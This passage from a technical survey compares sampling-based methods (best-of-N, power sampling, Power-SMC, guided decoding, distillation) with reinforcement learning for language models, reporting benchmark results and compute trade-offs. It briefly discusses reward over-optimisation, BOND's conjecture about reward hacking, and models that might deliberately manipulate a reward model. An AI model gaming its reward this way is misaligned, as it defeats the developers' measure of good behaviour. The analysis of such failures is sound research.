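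The table shows the highest chance of a good reply that each remedy can achieve in the example with overrated replies, assuming that RL reaches its target exactly and that the selection methods can draw as many replies as they need. The overrated replies score 2 in one column, as before, and 1.1 in the other.

| Method at its best setting | Overrated replies score 2 | Overrated replies score 1.1 |
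|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 88% | 88% |
| KL-regularised RL | 64% | 94% |
| χ² penalty, as in InferenceTimePessimism | 94% | 96% |
| Random pick from the top 31% | 97% | 97% |

Best-of-N does equally well in both columns because it uses only the ranking. KL-regularised RL does badly when errors are large, because its exponential weights magnify them, but it handles small errors better than best-of-N. The random pick does best partly because all good replies in the example are equally good. If some were much better than others, it would often miss the best ones. Finding the best setting for any of these methods requires knowing which replies are overrated.

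Neither sampling nor training is inherently safer, but best-of-N with a small N has one advantage, which is that it can't make any reply more than N times as likely. With N = 16, a harmful reply that the base model writes once in a million attempts will appear at most 16 times in a million. RL can reinforce such a reply repeatedly once training has found it. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, even the ideal KL-regularised model can multiply the odds of one reply over another by about 22,000. Best-of-N's protection comes from the small N rather than the fixed weights. Guided decoding also leaves the weights fixed, but at high strength it can push a model into text that it would almost never write. Gao and colleagues didn't test guided decoding, so their curves may not apply to it.

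Retraining the reward model addresses its errors directly. The developer collects new human comparisons on the replies that the optimised model now writes, trains a new reward model on them, and continues optimising from there. Gao and colleagues used their RL curve to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score is b × d × log k higher than with a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gain. This figure is calculated rather than measured. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the formula must fail once the rounds become too short. Someone using best-of-N could similarly retrain the reward model on comparisons of the replies it selects.

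All of these estimates assume that optimisation finds the reward model's errors by accident. Gao and colleagues note that their language models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and that the fitted curves may not hold for models that can.

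## Whether reinforcement learning adds anything that sampling cannot

If RL only reweights texts that the base model already produces, better sampling from the base model should recover the gains from RL. Most tests of this idea use mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers.

When people say that a base model can already solve a problem, they may mean one of three things. The first is only that a correct solution has a probability above zero. This is true of almost any text, so even a solution that would turn up once in 10³⁰ attempts counts. The second is that someone could find a correct solution within a practical number of attempts, say a few hundred. The third is that a sampling method could return the correct solution without a reward signal, which is anything that shows which attempts are right. Without such a signal, a hundred attempts of which one is correct are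 little help to someone who doesn't know the answer.

### Many attempts at the same problem

The best-known evidence that RL adds little comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The paper compares base models with their RL-trained versions on pass@k, the share of problems solved by at least one of k attempts. According to Clay and colleagues' summary, the trained models did better when k was small, but the base models caught up as k grew. Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mainly reduces the number of attempts a model needs to produce reasoning it was already capable of.

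The base model can catch up because pass@1 depends on reliability, while pass@k for large k depends on how many problems the model solves at least occasionally. Suppose a base model solves every problem with probability 0.05 per attempt, and RL raises this to 0.9 for half of the problems and lowers it to 0.001 for the other half. The trained model's pass@1 is 45%, compared with 5% for the base model. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solves practically all of them and the trained model only 61%.

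*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on 120 problems from the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition. Training Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO raised pass@1 from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, the two models were nearly equal, at 61.6% for the base model and 61.4% for the trained one.

These numbers measure whether a model can find a solution within a reasonable number of attempts. They don't show that the base model could replace the trained one for someone who can't check the attempts. Pass@k also counts a correct final answer reached by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Models don't guess uniformly, but the base model may benefit more from luck because it gave more varied final answers, with 9.4 different ones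 in 16 attempts on average, compared with 8.0 for the RL model.

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) disagree in *ProRL*, claiming that prolonged RL expands a model's reasoning boundaries. The experiments below did not compare short RL runs with much longer ones, so they can't settle that claim.

### The power distribution

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match RL with a single answer per problem, using no training, no reward and no answer checker. They started from the observation that RL-trained models mostly write solutions to which the base model already gives high probability. Their target is therefore the power distribution, which raises the base model's probability for each whole text to a power α and rescales:

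power(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_y p(y)^α.

At α = 1, this is the base model's own distribution. Karan and Du mostly used α = 4, so a text that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

The power distribution has the same form as the targets of conditioning and RL, because p(x)^α equals p(x) times p(x)^(α−1), with the model's own probability taking the place of a classifier's score. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, note that the power distribution is the target of KL-regularised RL when the reward is β(α − 1) log p(x).

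Lowering the temperature differs from this operation because it sharpens each next-token choice separately. Karan and Du show the difference with a model that writes two-letter texts. The text "ab" has probability 0.40, "ba" and "bb" have 0.25 each, and "aa" never occurs. These add up to 0.9, so the table shows them rescaled to sum to 1, which doesn't affect the comparison.

| First letter | Base model | Temperature 0.5 | Power distribution, α = 2 |
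|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| b | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

A model might start a text with "a", which leads to the single most likely text, or with "b", which leads to two less likely texts whose combined probability is higher. A temperature of 0.5 squares the total probability of the texts that start with each letter, so it favours "b". The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text before adding them up, so it favours "a". Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning, where an early mistake can look plausible but leave only unlikely ways to finish.

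The method works only if likely solutions are correct more often than unlikely ones. In the toy model with four replies, the most likely reply, "Oh no", is also the least friendly, and the power distribution with α = 2 raises its probability from 0.4 to 0.53.

### Proposing and accepting rewrites

Sampling from the power distribution exactly would require a sum over all texts, so Karan and Du use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method that needs only the ratio of two texts' probabilities. The model writes the answer in blocks of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25. After each new block, it repeats these steps ten times:

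1. Choose a random position anywhere in the text so far.
2. Rewrite everything from that position to the end of the current block.
3. Keep the new version with the probability given below, and otherwise return to the old one.

The probability of keeping the new version is the smaller of 1 and

( p(new)^α × q(old) ) / ( p(old)^α × q(new) ),

where q(new) is the probability of proposing the new version from the old one, and q(old) is the probability of the reverse proposal. The q terms stop the method from favouring texts merely because it proposes them often.

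For example, let α be 2 and let each proposal be a fresh reply from the toy model. If the current reply is "Oh no" and the proposal is "Well now", the ratio is (0.3² × 0.4) / (0.4² × 0.3), so the method accepts the change 75% of the time. It always accepts a change from "Well now" to "Oh no". After enough steps, "Oh no" is the current reply 53% of the time and "Well now" 30%, matching the power distribution.

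With real text, the number of steps needed can be enormous. Building the answer block by block gives each stage a better starting point but doesn't guarantee that ten rewrites are enough. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, answers averaged 679 tokens, and the method generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as writing one answer normally. This multiple grows with the length of the answer and would be about 85 for a 6,500-token answer at the same settings.

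### Power sampling against GRPO

Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO on MATH500, HumanEval's programming problems, and GPQA's difficult multiple-choice science questions. They trained the GRPO models only on mathematics problems, so HumanEval and GPQA test whether the training carries over to other subjects. Phi-3.5-mini had already been instruction-tuned.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
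|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| | Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| | GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| | Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| | Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
| | GRPO | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Base model | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
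| | Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| | Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
| | GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

For the two Qwen models, power sampling came within four percentage points of GRPO on mathematics and beat it on code. Its largest lead was with Phi on HumanEval, where it scored 73.2% against GRPO's 13.4%. That result is poor evidence about RL in general, because GRPO had lowered Phi's score. In one example, the trained model was asked to select strings that begin with a given prefix, and it wrote code that looked for the prefix twice in a row.

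On MATH500 and HumanEval, lowering the temperature alone accounts for 63% to 77% of power sampling's gain over the base model. Looking ahead to complete texts adds another 3 to 8 points on MATH500.

Power sampling also avoided RL's loss of breadth. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above 1 and matched the base model's at large k. GRPO's answers clustered tightly around the texts most likely under the base model, while power sampling's were nearly as likely but more spread out, which helps explain the difference.

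### Whether the samplers reach their target

*Scalable Power Sampling*, by Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, replaces the repeated rewriting with a forecast of how promising each token's continuations are, much as guided decoding does. The method lowers the temperature and then uses the forecast to adjust each token's probability. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues report that it matches or beats GRPO and responds more than ten times faster than Karan and Du's sampler.

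Talwar and colleagues doubt that any of these methods samples from the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. The forecast averages over sampled continuations that may be hundreds of tokens long, and their probabilities differ so widely that the most likely one determines nearly the whole average. As α grows, Karan and Du's sampler accepts almost only rewrites that raise the text's probability, so it tends to get stuck.

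A third method, Power-SMC, applies sequential Monte Carlo to the same target. Talwar and colleagues ran it with 64 texts at once and measured the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted texts that would be as informative as the weighted batch. The effective sample size fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens of each resampling. By the end, the 64 texts had only six distinct beginnings among them.

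They then tested how much of Power-SMC's accuracy comes from its target, the power distribution, by comparing it with two methods that don't try to approximate that distribution. The first draws several low-temperature answers and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token. The second generates 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, continues only from copies of the four most likely partial answers. The table gives accuracy on MATH500.

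| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Best-of-N | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
| Best-of-N with copying | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |

Best-of-N with copying recovered nearly all of Power-SMC's gain on mathematics. On GPQA it did worse than low temperature alone for all three models, but Power-SMC hardly helped there either. Talwar and colleagues conclude that these samplers work by selecting likely texts. They did not compare the accuracy of best-of-N with that of Karan and Du's sampler, so their case against that sampler is based only on how it behaved.

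Getting closer to the target distribution isn't always desirable. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B directly towards the power distribution, the model ended up giving very short answers, because each extra token lowers a text's probability. The samplers avoid this partly because they don't fully reach that distribution.

This criticism concerns why power sampling works and leaves open whether sampling can replace RL. Best-of-N scored by the model's own probabilities is also a sampling method that needs no reward signal, and it is simpler than power sampling. If it matched RL, the argument that RL only reweights the base model would be stronger.

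### Harder problems

Zhang and colleagues tested power sampling against a stronger RL baseline and on harder problems. Like Karan and Du, they used 16 blocks, ten rewrites per block and α = 4, but they allowed answers of up to 8,192 tokens.

| Test | Base model | Greedy decoding | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
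| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

Power sampling beat ordinary sampling on MATH-500 but recovered only 18% of the gain from RL. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement and never meaningfully beat greedy decoding.

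The MATH-500 result differs from Karan and Du's partly because the two groups measured gains from different baselines. Zhang and colleagues' ordinary sampling used a temperature of 0.6 and dropped unlikely tokens, so it was already somewhat sharpened. If Karan and Du's gains are also measured from low-temperature sampling, power sampling closes 61% of the gap to GRPO for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 70% for Qwen2.5-7B. Both figures are still far above 18%, because power sampling gained less and RL gained more in the newer experiment.

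On AIME, the sampler may have been part of the problem. Answers could be longer but were still split into 16 blocks, so each block could be 512 tokens and ten rewrites had to improve much more text. The share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so favouring likely text can encourage it. The experiment shows that this sampler cannot recover RL's gain on AIME at this budget, but a better sampler might recover more of it.

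Even where power sampling helped, it didn't make more problems solvable. With eight attempts at each MATH-500 problem, Qwen3-4B solved 400 of the 500 with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling. Power sampling mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

To find out what the RL model did differently, Zhang and colleagues ran it alongside the base model. At each step, they compared the two models' most likely next tokens. If the tokens differed, they used the RL model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

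The models' choices differed at only about 4% of positions, but using the RL model's choices at those positions recovered 90.5% of its pass@1 gain on AIME (95% confidence interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, the same procedure recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models.

The borrowed tokens were few but changed the text considerably. A typical answer contained about 250 of them, and the base model had to continue from each one. The base model averaged 3,248 tokens per answer on its own and 6,217 with the borrowed tokens, close to the RL model's 6,504.

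The first borrowed word was always "Alright", the word that began the RL model's answers. Zhang and colleagues tried giving the base model only this word. They also tried several other partial substitutes.

| How Qwen3-4B wrote its answers | AIME pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, then its own top token wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
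| RL model's top token wherever the models disagree | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |

Starting with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain without further use of the RL model. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, found something similar in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They left its weights unchanged and used RL to train a single vector, which they added to the activations in its last layer. This closed over half of the accuracy gap between the base model and full RL training, largely by making answers start with "To". Adding "To" to each prompt without the vector gave about three quarters of the vector's benefit. The effect was weaker in a Llama model.

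A developer can easily copy an opening word once somebody has found it, but the later choices are harder to copy. Most of those that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% involved openings or reflective words such as "Wait". The RL model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer, often before checking a result. But when a fixed rule made the base model write "Wait" where a pause seemed likely, accuracy fell to 4.5%. RL had apparently trained the model to check results when that was useful, which a rule for inserting the word couldn't reproduce.

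The mixture of the two models also kept more of the base model's variety. For Qwen3-4B, the mixture overtook the RL model as the number of attempts increased.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Borrowed tokens | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

Borrowed tokens have a statistically significant lead over the RL model at 256 attempts (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0 points). Their lead over the base model is less certain (−0.3 to 10.7). Picking one of the two models at random for each whole answer, with the RL model picked 92% of the time, reached only 61.5%. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with 72.5% for borrowed tokens, 66.8% for the RL model and 68.3% for the base model.

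The RL model solved no more problems than the base model in 256 attempts, but some of its choices were useful when combined with the base model's variety. This weakens the inference from pass@k that RL only improves reliability. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that RL created reasoning the base model could never produce. Their procedure can't replace RL, because it needs the RL-trained model at every step to decide which tokens to change.

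### When likely answers outvote correct ones

A common way to choose among attempts without a reward signal is majority voting, which returns the final answer reached most often. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found that sharpening the distribution before voting often makes the result worse, although it is intended to make each vote come from a better solution.

Suppose three solutions, each with probability 0.2, reach the right answer. One solution with probability 0.3 reaches a wrong answer, and the remaining 0.1 is divided among many rare texts. The right answer wins an ordinary vote by 60% to 30%. Raising each solution's probability to the fourth power reverses the result, giving the wrong answer about 63% and the right one about 37%. This happens because the power distribution gives more weight to the most likely individual text, whereas a vote adds up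 the probabilities of all the solutions that reach the same answer.

Yang and colleagues drew eight solutions to each problem from three models and weighted the votes according to the power distribution with α = 4. This weighting gave lower accuracy than equal votes in seven of nine combinations of model and test. The largest drop was on competition mathematics, where a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model fell from 34.1% to 15.7%, below the 21.5% it scored with a single unsharpened solution.

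In one typical case, sharpening raised the average probability of a correct solution from about 0.43 to 0.46, but the right answer's margin over the most likely wrong answer fell from 0.13 to -0.07. Pass@k can't detect this change because it records only whether a correct solution appears.

A fixed α also affects some problems much more than others, because the gaps between solutions' log-probabilities vary. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced each probability with its rank among the eight solutions and limited the extra weight for the highest ranks. This removed the large losses, leaving a drop of at most one percentage point.

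Their main test reweighted eight existing solutions instead of drawing new ones from the power distribution. With so few solutions, one likely solution can dominate the vote, so drawing new ones might give different results. On another dataset, they found that weighted votes and repeated Power-SMC runs agreed on 99.6% of questions, but those weighted votes came from a Power-SMC batch, so that check doesn't cover the reweighting of ordinary samples in the main test.

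### When the base model hardly ever succeeds

RL is also limited by sampling, because it can reinforce only what the model produces during training. Clay and colleagues tested this by using supervised training to change how often several models wrote a particular film quotation, then using RL to reward the models for producing it. The table shows four of the starting points.

| Model | Before RL | After RL |
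|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to write the quotation | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The larger Qwen3 model never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, so RL had nothing to reinforce. The quotation's probability was almost certainly above zero, so a nonzero probability under the base model is weak evidence of what RL can achieve in practice.

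Results also depend on how a developer uses the training samples, because RL can miss useful solutions that a better search would find. In *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR*, Zeng, Jing and colleagues (2026) made training attempts less alike by adding different vectors to the model's activations during some of them. With the same number of attempts per problem, this raised average accuracy across six mathematics tests by 4.9 points over ordinary GRPO for Qwen3-1.7B and by 1.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

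Clay and colleagues argue that a more informative reward can overcome the limit altogether. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. One version was rewarded only for the correct final answer. Another also received partial credit when a second language model judged that it had found any of five important parts of the solution.

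| Starting point | Before RL | Reward for final answer only | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the correct solution | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Trained away from the correct solution | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Partial credit made a very large difference to the unmodified model. Clay and colleagues interpret this as RL teaching new behaviour, and report that the model combined separate steps into solutions unlike the one they had used for supervised training. But a model that succeeds 3.9% of the time has a 99% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts, so sampling could already find the correct answer in a moderate number of attempts, given some way to recognise it. The experiment is better evidence that partial credit can make a rare success reliable than that RL teaches new behaviour.

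The model trained away from the solution is a closer test of new ability. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it learned some of the intermediate steps, but it never gave the correct answer in 128 evaluation samples. It might have done so with more training.

The partial credit also gave the model a lot of information, because Clay and colleagues had to know the important steps before they could reward them. Sequential Monte Carlo could use the same judge to favour promising unfinished solutions without changing the model's weights. Clay and colleagues did not compare RL with this method, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the improvement required RL or only a more informative score.

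## Cost, flexibility and combining the two

When sampling and RL give similar results, a developer can choose between them based on how much compute they use. RL uses extra compute once, during training, while guidance and filtering use it for every reply. RL therefore uses less in total if the model answers enough queries with the same goal.

### A break-even calculation

One unit here is the computation needed to write one reply. An RL run might sample a million replies, about as many as the OLMo 2 run that Lambert describes. If the reward model is as large as the language model, each reply takes 1 unit to write, about 1 to score and about 3 to learn from. Learning takes about 3 because it involves running the model forwards and then calculating gradients, which is roughly twice as much work. The whole run therefore takes about 5 million units.

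Best-of-N writes and scores N replies for each one it returns, which takes 2N units, while the trained model takes 1. RL therefore uses fewer units in total, including training, after 5,000,000 / (2N − 1) replies. Developers rarely find good training settings on the first try, so the last column of the table assumes ten runs, nine of them discarded.

| N | Extra units per reply | Break-even, one run | Break-even, ten runs |
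|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 714,000 replies | 7.1 million |
| 16 | 31 | 161,000 | 1.6 million |
| 64 | 127 | 39,000 | 394,000 |

A service that handles a million queries a day would pass the largest of these figures in about a week, while a research group that needs answers to 5,000 questions would not reach the smallest.

The calculation assumes that both methods give equally good replies of equal length. On MATH500, Ji and colleagues measured an average of 682 tokens per reply for a GRPO-trained model and 640 for its base model, so length hardly mattered there. But the RL model that Zhang and colleagues tested on AIME wrote twice as many tokens as its base model. If the trained model's replies were twice as long, the break-even point for best-of-4 would rise from 714,000 to 833,000 replies, but would barely change for best-of-64.

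A filter that seldom rejects anything takes much less compute than best-of-N. If it discards 2% of replies and its classifier is a tenth of the model's size, it adds only 0.12 units of compute per reply. A million-sample RL run with that classifier as the reward would save compute overall only after about 33 million replies.

### Computation and waiting time

Best-of-N with 64 candidates generates 64 times as much text as a single reply, but the user doesn't wait 64 times as long. The candidates don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor (GPU) can generate them together, reading the model's weights from memory once to produce the next token of every candidate. The user waits only for the longest candidate and the scoring. Karan and Du's Markov chain sampler can't run its rewrites in parallel, because it must accept or reject each one before it starts the next.

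Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on MATH500 in *Power-SMC*. Both samplers in the table are designed to sample from the power distribution, and Power-SMC generates 64 candidates in parallel. Waiting times are shown as multiples of the time ordinary decoding takes.

| Model | Markov chain sampling | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.2 | 1.5 |
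| Phi-3.5-mini | 16.1 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 1.6 |

Power-SMC, the faster method, probably does more computation than Markov chain sampling. Azizi and colleagues calculate that Markov chain sampling takes 1 + M(K + 1)/4 times as much computation as ordinary decoding, where K is the number of blocks in the answer and M is the number of rewrites per block. With ten rewrites per block and blocks of 64 tokens, a 679-token answer, the average length Karan and Du reported, takes about 30 times as much computation as ordinary decoding. Power-SMC with 64 candidates takes roughly 64 times as much.

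Power-SMC's 64 candidates need less memory than their number suggests, because many of them share a beginning. After a resampling step, there are only about 14 distinct beginnings, and the software can store each one once. With Qwen2.5-7B, memory use peaked at 18.4 GB, which fits on a consumer graphics card and is 2.9 GB more than writing a single answer takes.

These timings apply to someone with a GPU to themselves. On a busy server, the operator already fills each batch with other people's queries, so generating 64 candidates for one user takes up capacity that could have served dozens of others. The operator's costs then depend on total computation, even if each user's wait is short.

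Ji and colleagues' sampler also does its extra work in parallel. It considers eight candidates at a time and writes eight trial continuations of each. In the case where Markov chain sampling was slowest, at 2.5 minutes per question, their sampler took 0.22 minutes. Guided decoding has to finish each token before it starts the next, but its extra models are usually small or can run alongside the main one. GeDi, for example, increased the time per token by about 60%.

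### What fixed weights allow

The operator can change a steering method's strength for every request. If one user of a writing assistant wants strongly formal text and another wants only slightly more formal text, the same model can serve both in the same batch. With RL, the developer fixes β before training, and a different strength or attribute requires another run. Training only a small set of add-on weights for each attribute means each run takes less compute, but a new strength or attribute still requires its own run.

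Steering can also work without the weights, although it usually needs something else from the model's owner.

| Method | Extra models to train | Access to the main model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering, best-of-N | Classifier or reward model for finished texts | Outputs only |
| FUDGE, tokenwise Controlled Decoding | Prefix scorer | Next-token probabilities |
| DExperts | Expert and anti-expert | Next-token probabilities |
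| PPLM | Attribute model | Activations and gradients |
| Power-SMC | None | Next-token probabilities |
| RL | Reward model, unless a program checks the answers | Weights |

An interface that returns only text therefore permits filtering and best-of-N but rules out steering each token.

Changing the goal can still require training. Peysakhovich and Berman (2026) point out in *Reward Weighted Classifier-Free Guidance as Policy Improvement in Autoregressive Models* that a prefix scorer that predicts a single reward becomes useless when the reward changes. No new training is needed if the new reward is a weighted sum of rewards that already have scorers. For example, a developer with one scorer for helpfulness and another for safety can double the weight on safety by doubling the safety scorer's output. This works because the scorers predict average rewards, and the average of a weighted sum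 is the weighted sum of the averages.

This shortcut fails for other kinds of reward. Suppose a user wants replies of about 100 words, and one opening leads to a 50-word reply half the time and a 150-word reply the other half. A scorer that predicts length would predict 100 words and rate the opening as perfect, even though every reply would be off by 50 words.

Because steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, it improves safety only while somebody runs it. A developer who publishes a model can't make other people use the steering, whereas RL changes the published model itself.

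### Distilling best-of-N

Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another model or of a slower procedure. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) train a model so that its single reply resembles the one best-of-N would select. The target distribution stays the same, but the extra computation moves from generation to training.

KL-regularised RL could have the same target. If no texts tie in score, best-of-N multiplies a text's probability by N × u^(N−1), where u is again the share of the base model's texts that score lower. KL-regularised RL multiplies it by exp(r/β), up to rescaling. If the reward r is log u and β = 1/(N − 1), this factor is u^(N−1), so the two distributions are identical. For example, best-of-16 has the same target as RL with this reward and a penalty of β = 1/15.

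The reward log u penalises bad texts more than it favours excellent ones. Moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd raises the reward as much as moving from the 50th to the top. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that reward hacking is less likely because of this and because the reward depends only on how texts rank. However, a text that the reward model wrongly ranks first still gets the highest reward.

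BOND trains a model to reduce the KL divergence in both directions. To reduce KL(best-of-N ‖ model), it draws N texts from the base model and trains on the best one. To reduce KL(model ‖ best-of-N), it samples from the model in training, estimates each text's u by comparing it with other samples, and applies an RL update. Sessa and colleagues tested this on news summaries with N = 8, estimating u from 16 samples per prompt. An equal mix of the two objectives reduced both divergences and raised the summaries' reward rank about as much as the RL update alone, while training only on the best texts raised it less.

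Training takes a lot of compute when N is large, so BOND works in rounds. Taking the best of two replies that are each the best of two gives the best of four. Ten rounds of distilling best-of-2 are therefore meant to approximate best-of-1,024, even though each step chooses between only two replies. But if the reward model is flawed, those ten rounds lead to the same over-optimisation as picking the best of 1,024 replies.

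### Distilling power sampling

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, do the same for the power distribution. They ran Karan and Du's sampler once on 500 training problems, stored the answers, and trained the base model on them as ordinary examples. This minimises KL(target ‖ model) and needs no reward or answer checker. The table gives Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, averaged over four runs.

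| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.8% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| Distilled model | 64.3% | 72.2% | – |

The distilled model at low temperature matches power sampling without the slow rewriting. Much of that accuracy comes from the low temperature. Running the base model at low temperature, which requires no training, gives better results than running the distilled model at ordinary temperature. A fair comparison runs both models at low temperature, where distillation adds 3.9 percentage points.

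Training on the sampler's answers also recovers the compute it requires quickly. If one ordinary answer takes one unit of compute, the sampler's 500 answers take 4,400 units, because it uses 8.8 times the tokens of ordinary decoding. Three passes of training over them would take another 4,500. Each later answer saves 7.8 units, so the total of 8,900 is recovered after about 1,100 answers. This break-even point is far lower than the RL run's because the training set is so small.

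Tomihari and Sato also show exactly when sharpening helps. As the power α increases, average accuracy changes at a rate equal to the covariance between an answer's correctness and its log-probability. In the toy model with four replies, the covariance between friendliness and log-probability is −0.10, and raising α from 1 to 2 lowers the average friendliness score from 0.38 to 0.30. Distillation would build that drop into the weights, and changing a setting could no longer undo it.

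### Training for a known sampling procedure

A developer who has the compute to draw many samples per query may want to keep sampling and train the model to work well with it. Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, contrast this approach with BoNBoN, a method by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch. Like BOND, BoNBoN trains a model to imitate best-of-N with a single sample.

Compute Aligned Training trains the model hardest on problems where a better single attempt would most improve the final result. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. This probability rises with p at a rate of N(1 − p)^(N−1). With N = 64, the rate is 34 for a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, and practically zero for one that it solves half the time. Ordinary training would keep training the model on the easier problem, although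 64 attempts already solve it. Compute Aligned Training instead multiplies each example's effect on the weights by a factor based on this rate, which adds no computation.

In a supervised experiment, Ousherovitch and Tewari trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on the MATH dataset. Optimizing for 64 attempts per problem raised pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% and lowered pass@1 from 15.8% to 13.5%. The standard errors are about 2 points, so the gain is more certain than the loss. The gain is useful only to someone who can tell which of the 64 answers is right.

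Majority voting avoids that problem, but the evidence for it is weaker. For majority voting, the method gives most weight to problems where the right answer is close to winning the vote. With GRPO, the accuracy of a 16-way vote rose from 19.2% to 23.0%, again with standard errors of about 2 points. The model that reached 23.0% was trained for a 4-way vote, and the one trained for an 8-way vote reached only 20.9%.

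For best-of-N, the weight is N × u^(N−1), the factor by which best-of-N changes a text's probability. In one test, Ousherovitch and Tewari had a model write a protein sequence whose tendency to repel water offset that of a given protein. A single sequence earned an average reward of 7.26 after ordinary RL and 5.82 after training for best-of-4. When they kept the best of four sequences, the reward was 8.02 after ordinary RL and 9.05 after training for best-of-4. So the best way to train a model depends on how people will sample from it.

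### A strength setting for a trained model

Classifier-free guidance combines trained weights with a strength that the user can adjust. It comes from diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. Developers train one model to work both with and without a label, then exaggerate the difference between its two predictions. For a language model and the label "good", the rule is

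new probability ∝ P(t | s) × ( P(t | s, good) / P(t | s) )^ω.

By Bayes' rule, the ratio in brackets is P(good | s, t) / P(good | s). The formula is therefore FUDGE's rule with a strength of ω, except that the labelled model replaces the separate prefix scorer. Quark also puts a reward label before the prompt, but always uses it at a strength of 1.

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, connect diffusion guidance to RL. They weight each action by a function of its advantage, which is how much better it does than the current policy's average action in the same situation. They prove that, under certain conditions on this function, the new policy earns more reward than the old one, even when the function is raised to a power. The user can therefore adjust the amount of improvement after training by changing the power.

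The guarantee covers only reward, so the output may not follow the intended distribution. Squaring the toy model's forecast at each token doesn't produce that distribution, but it still raises average friendliness from 0.38 to 0.58.

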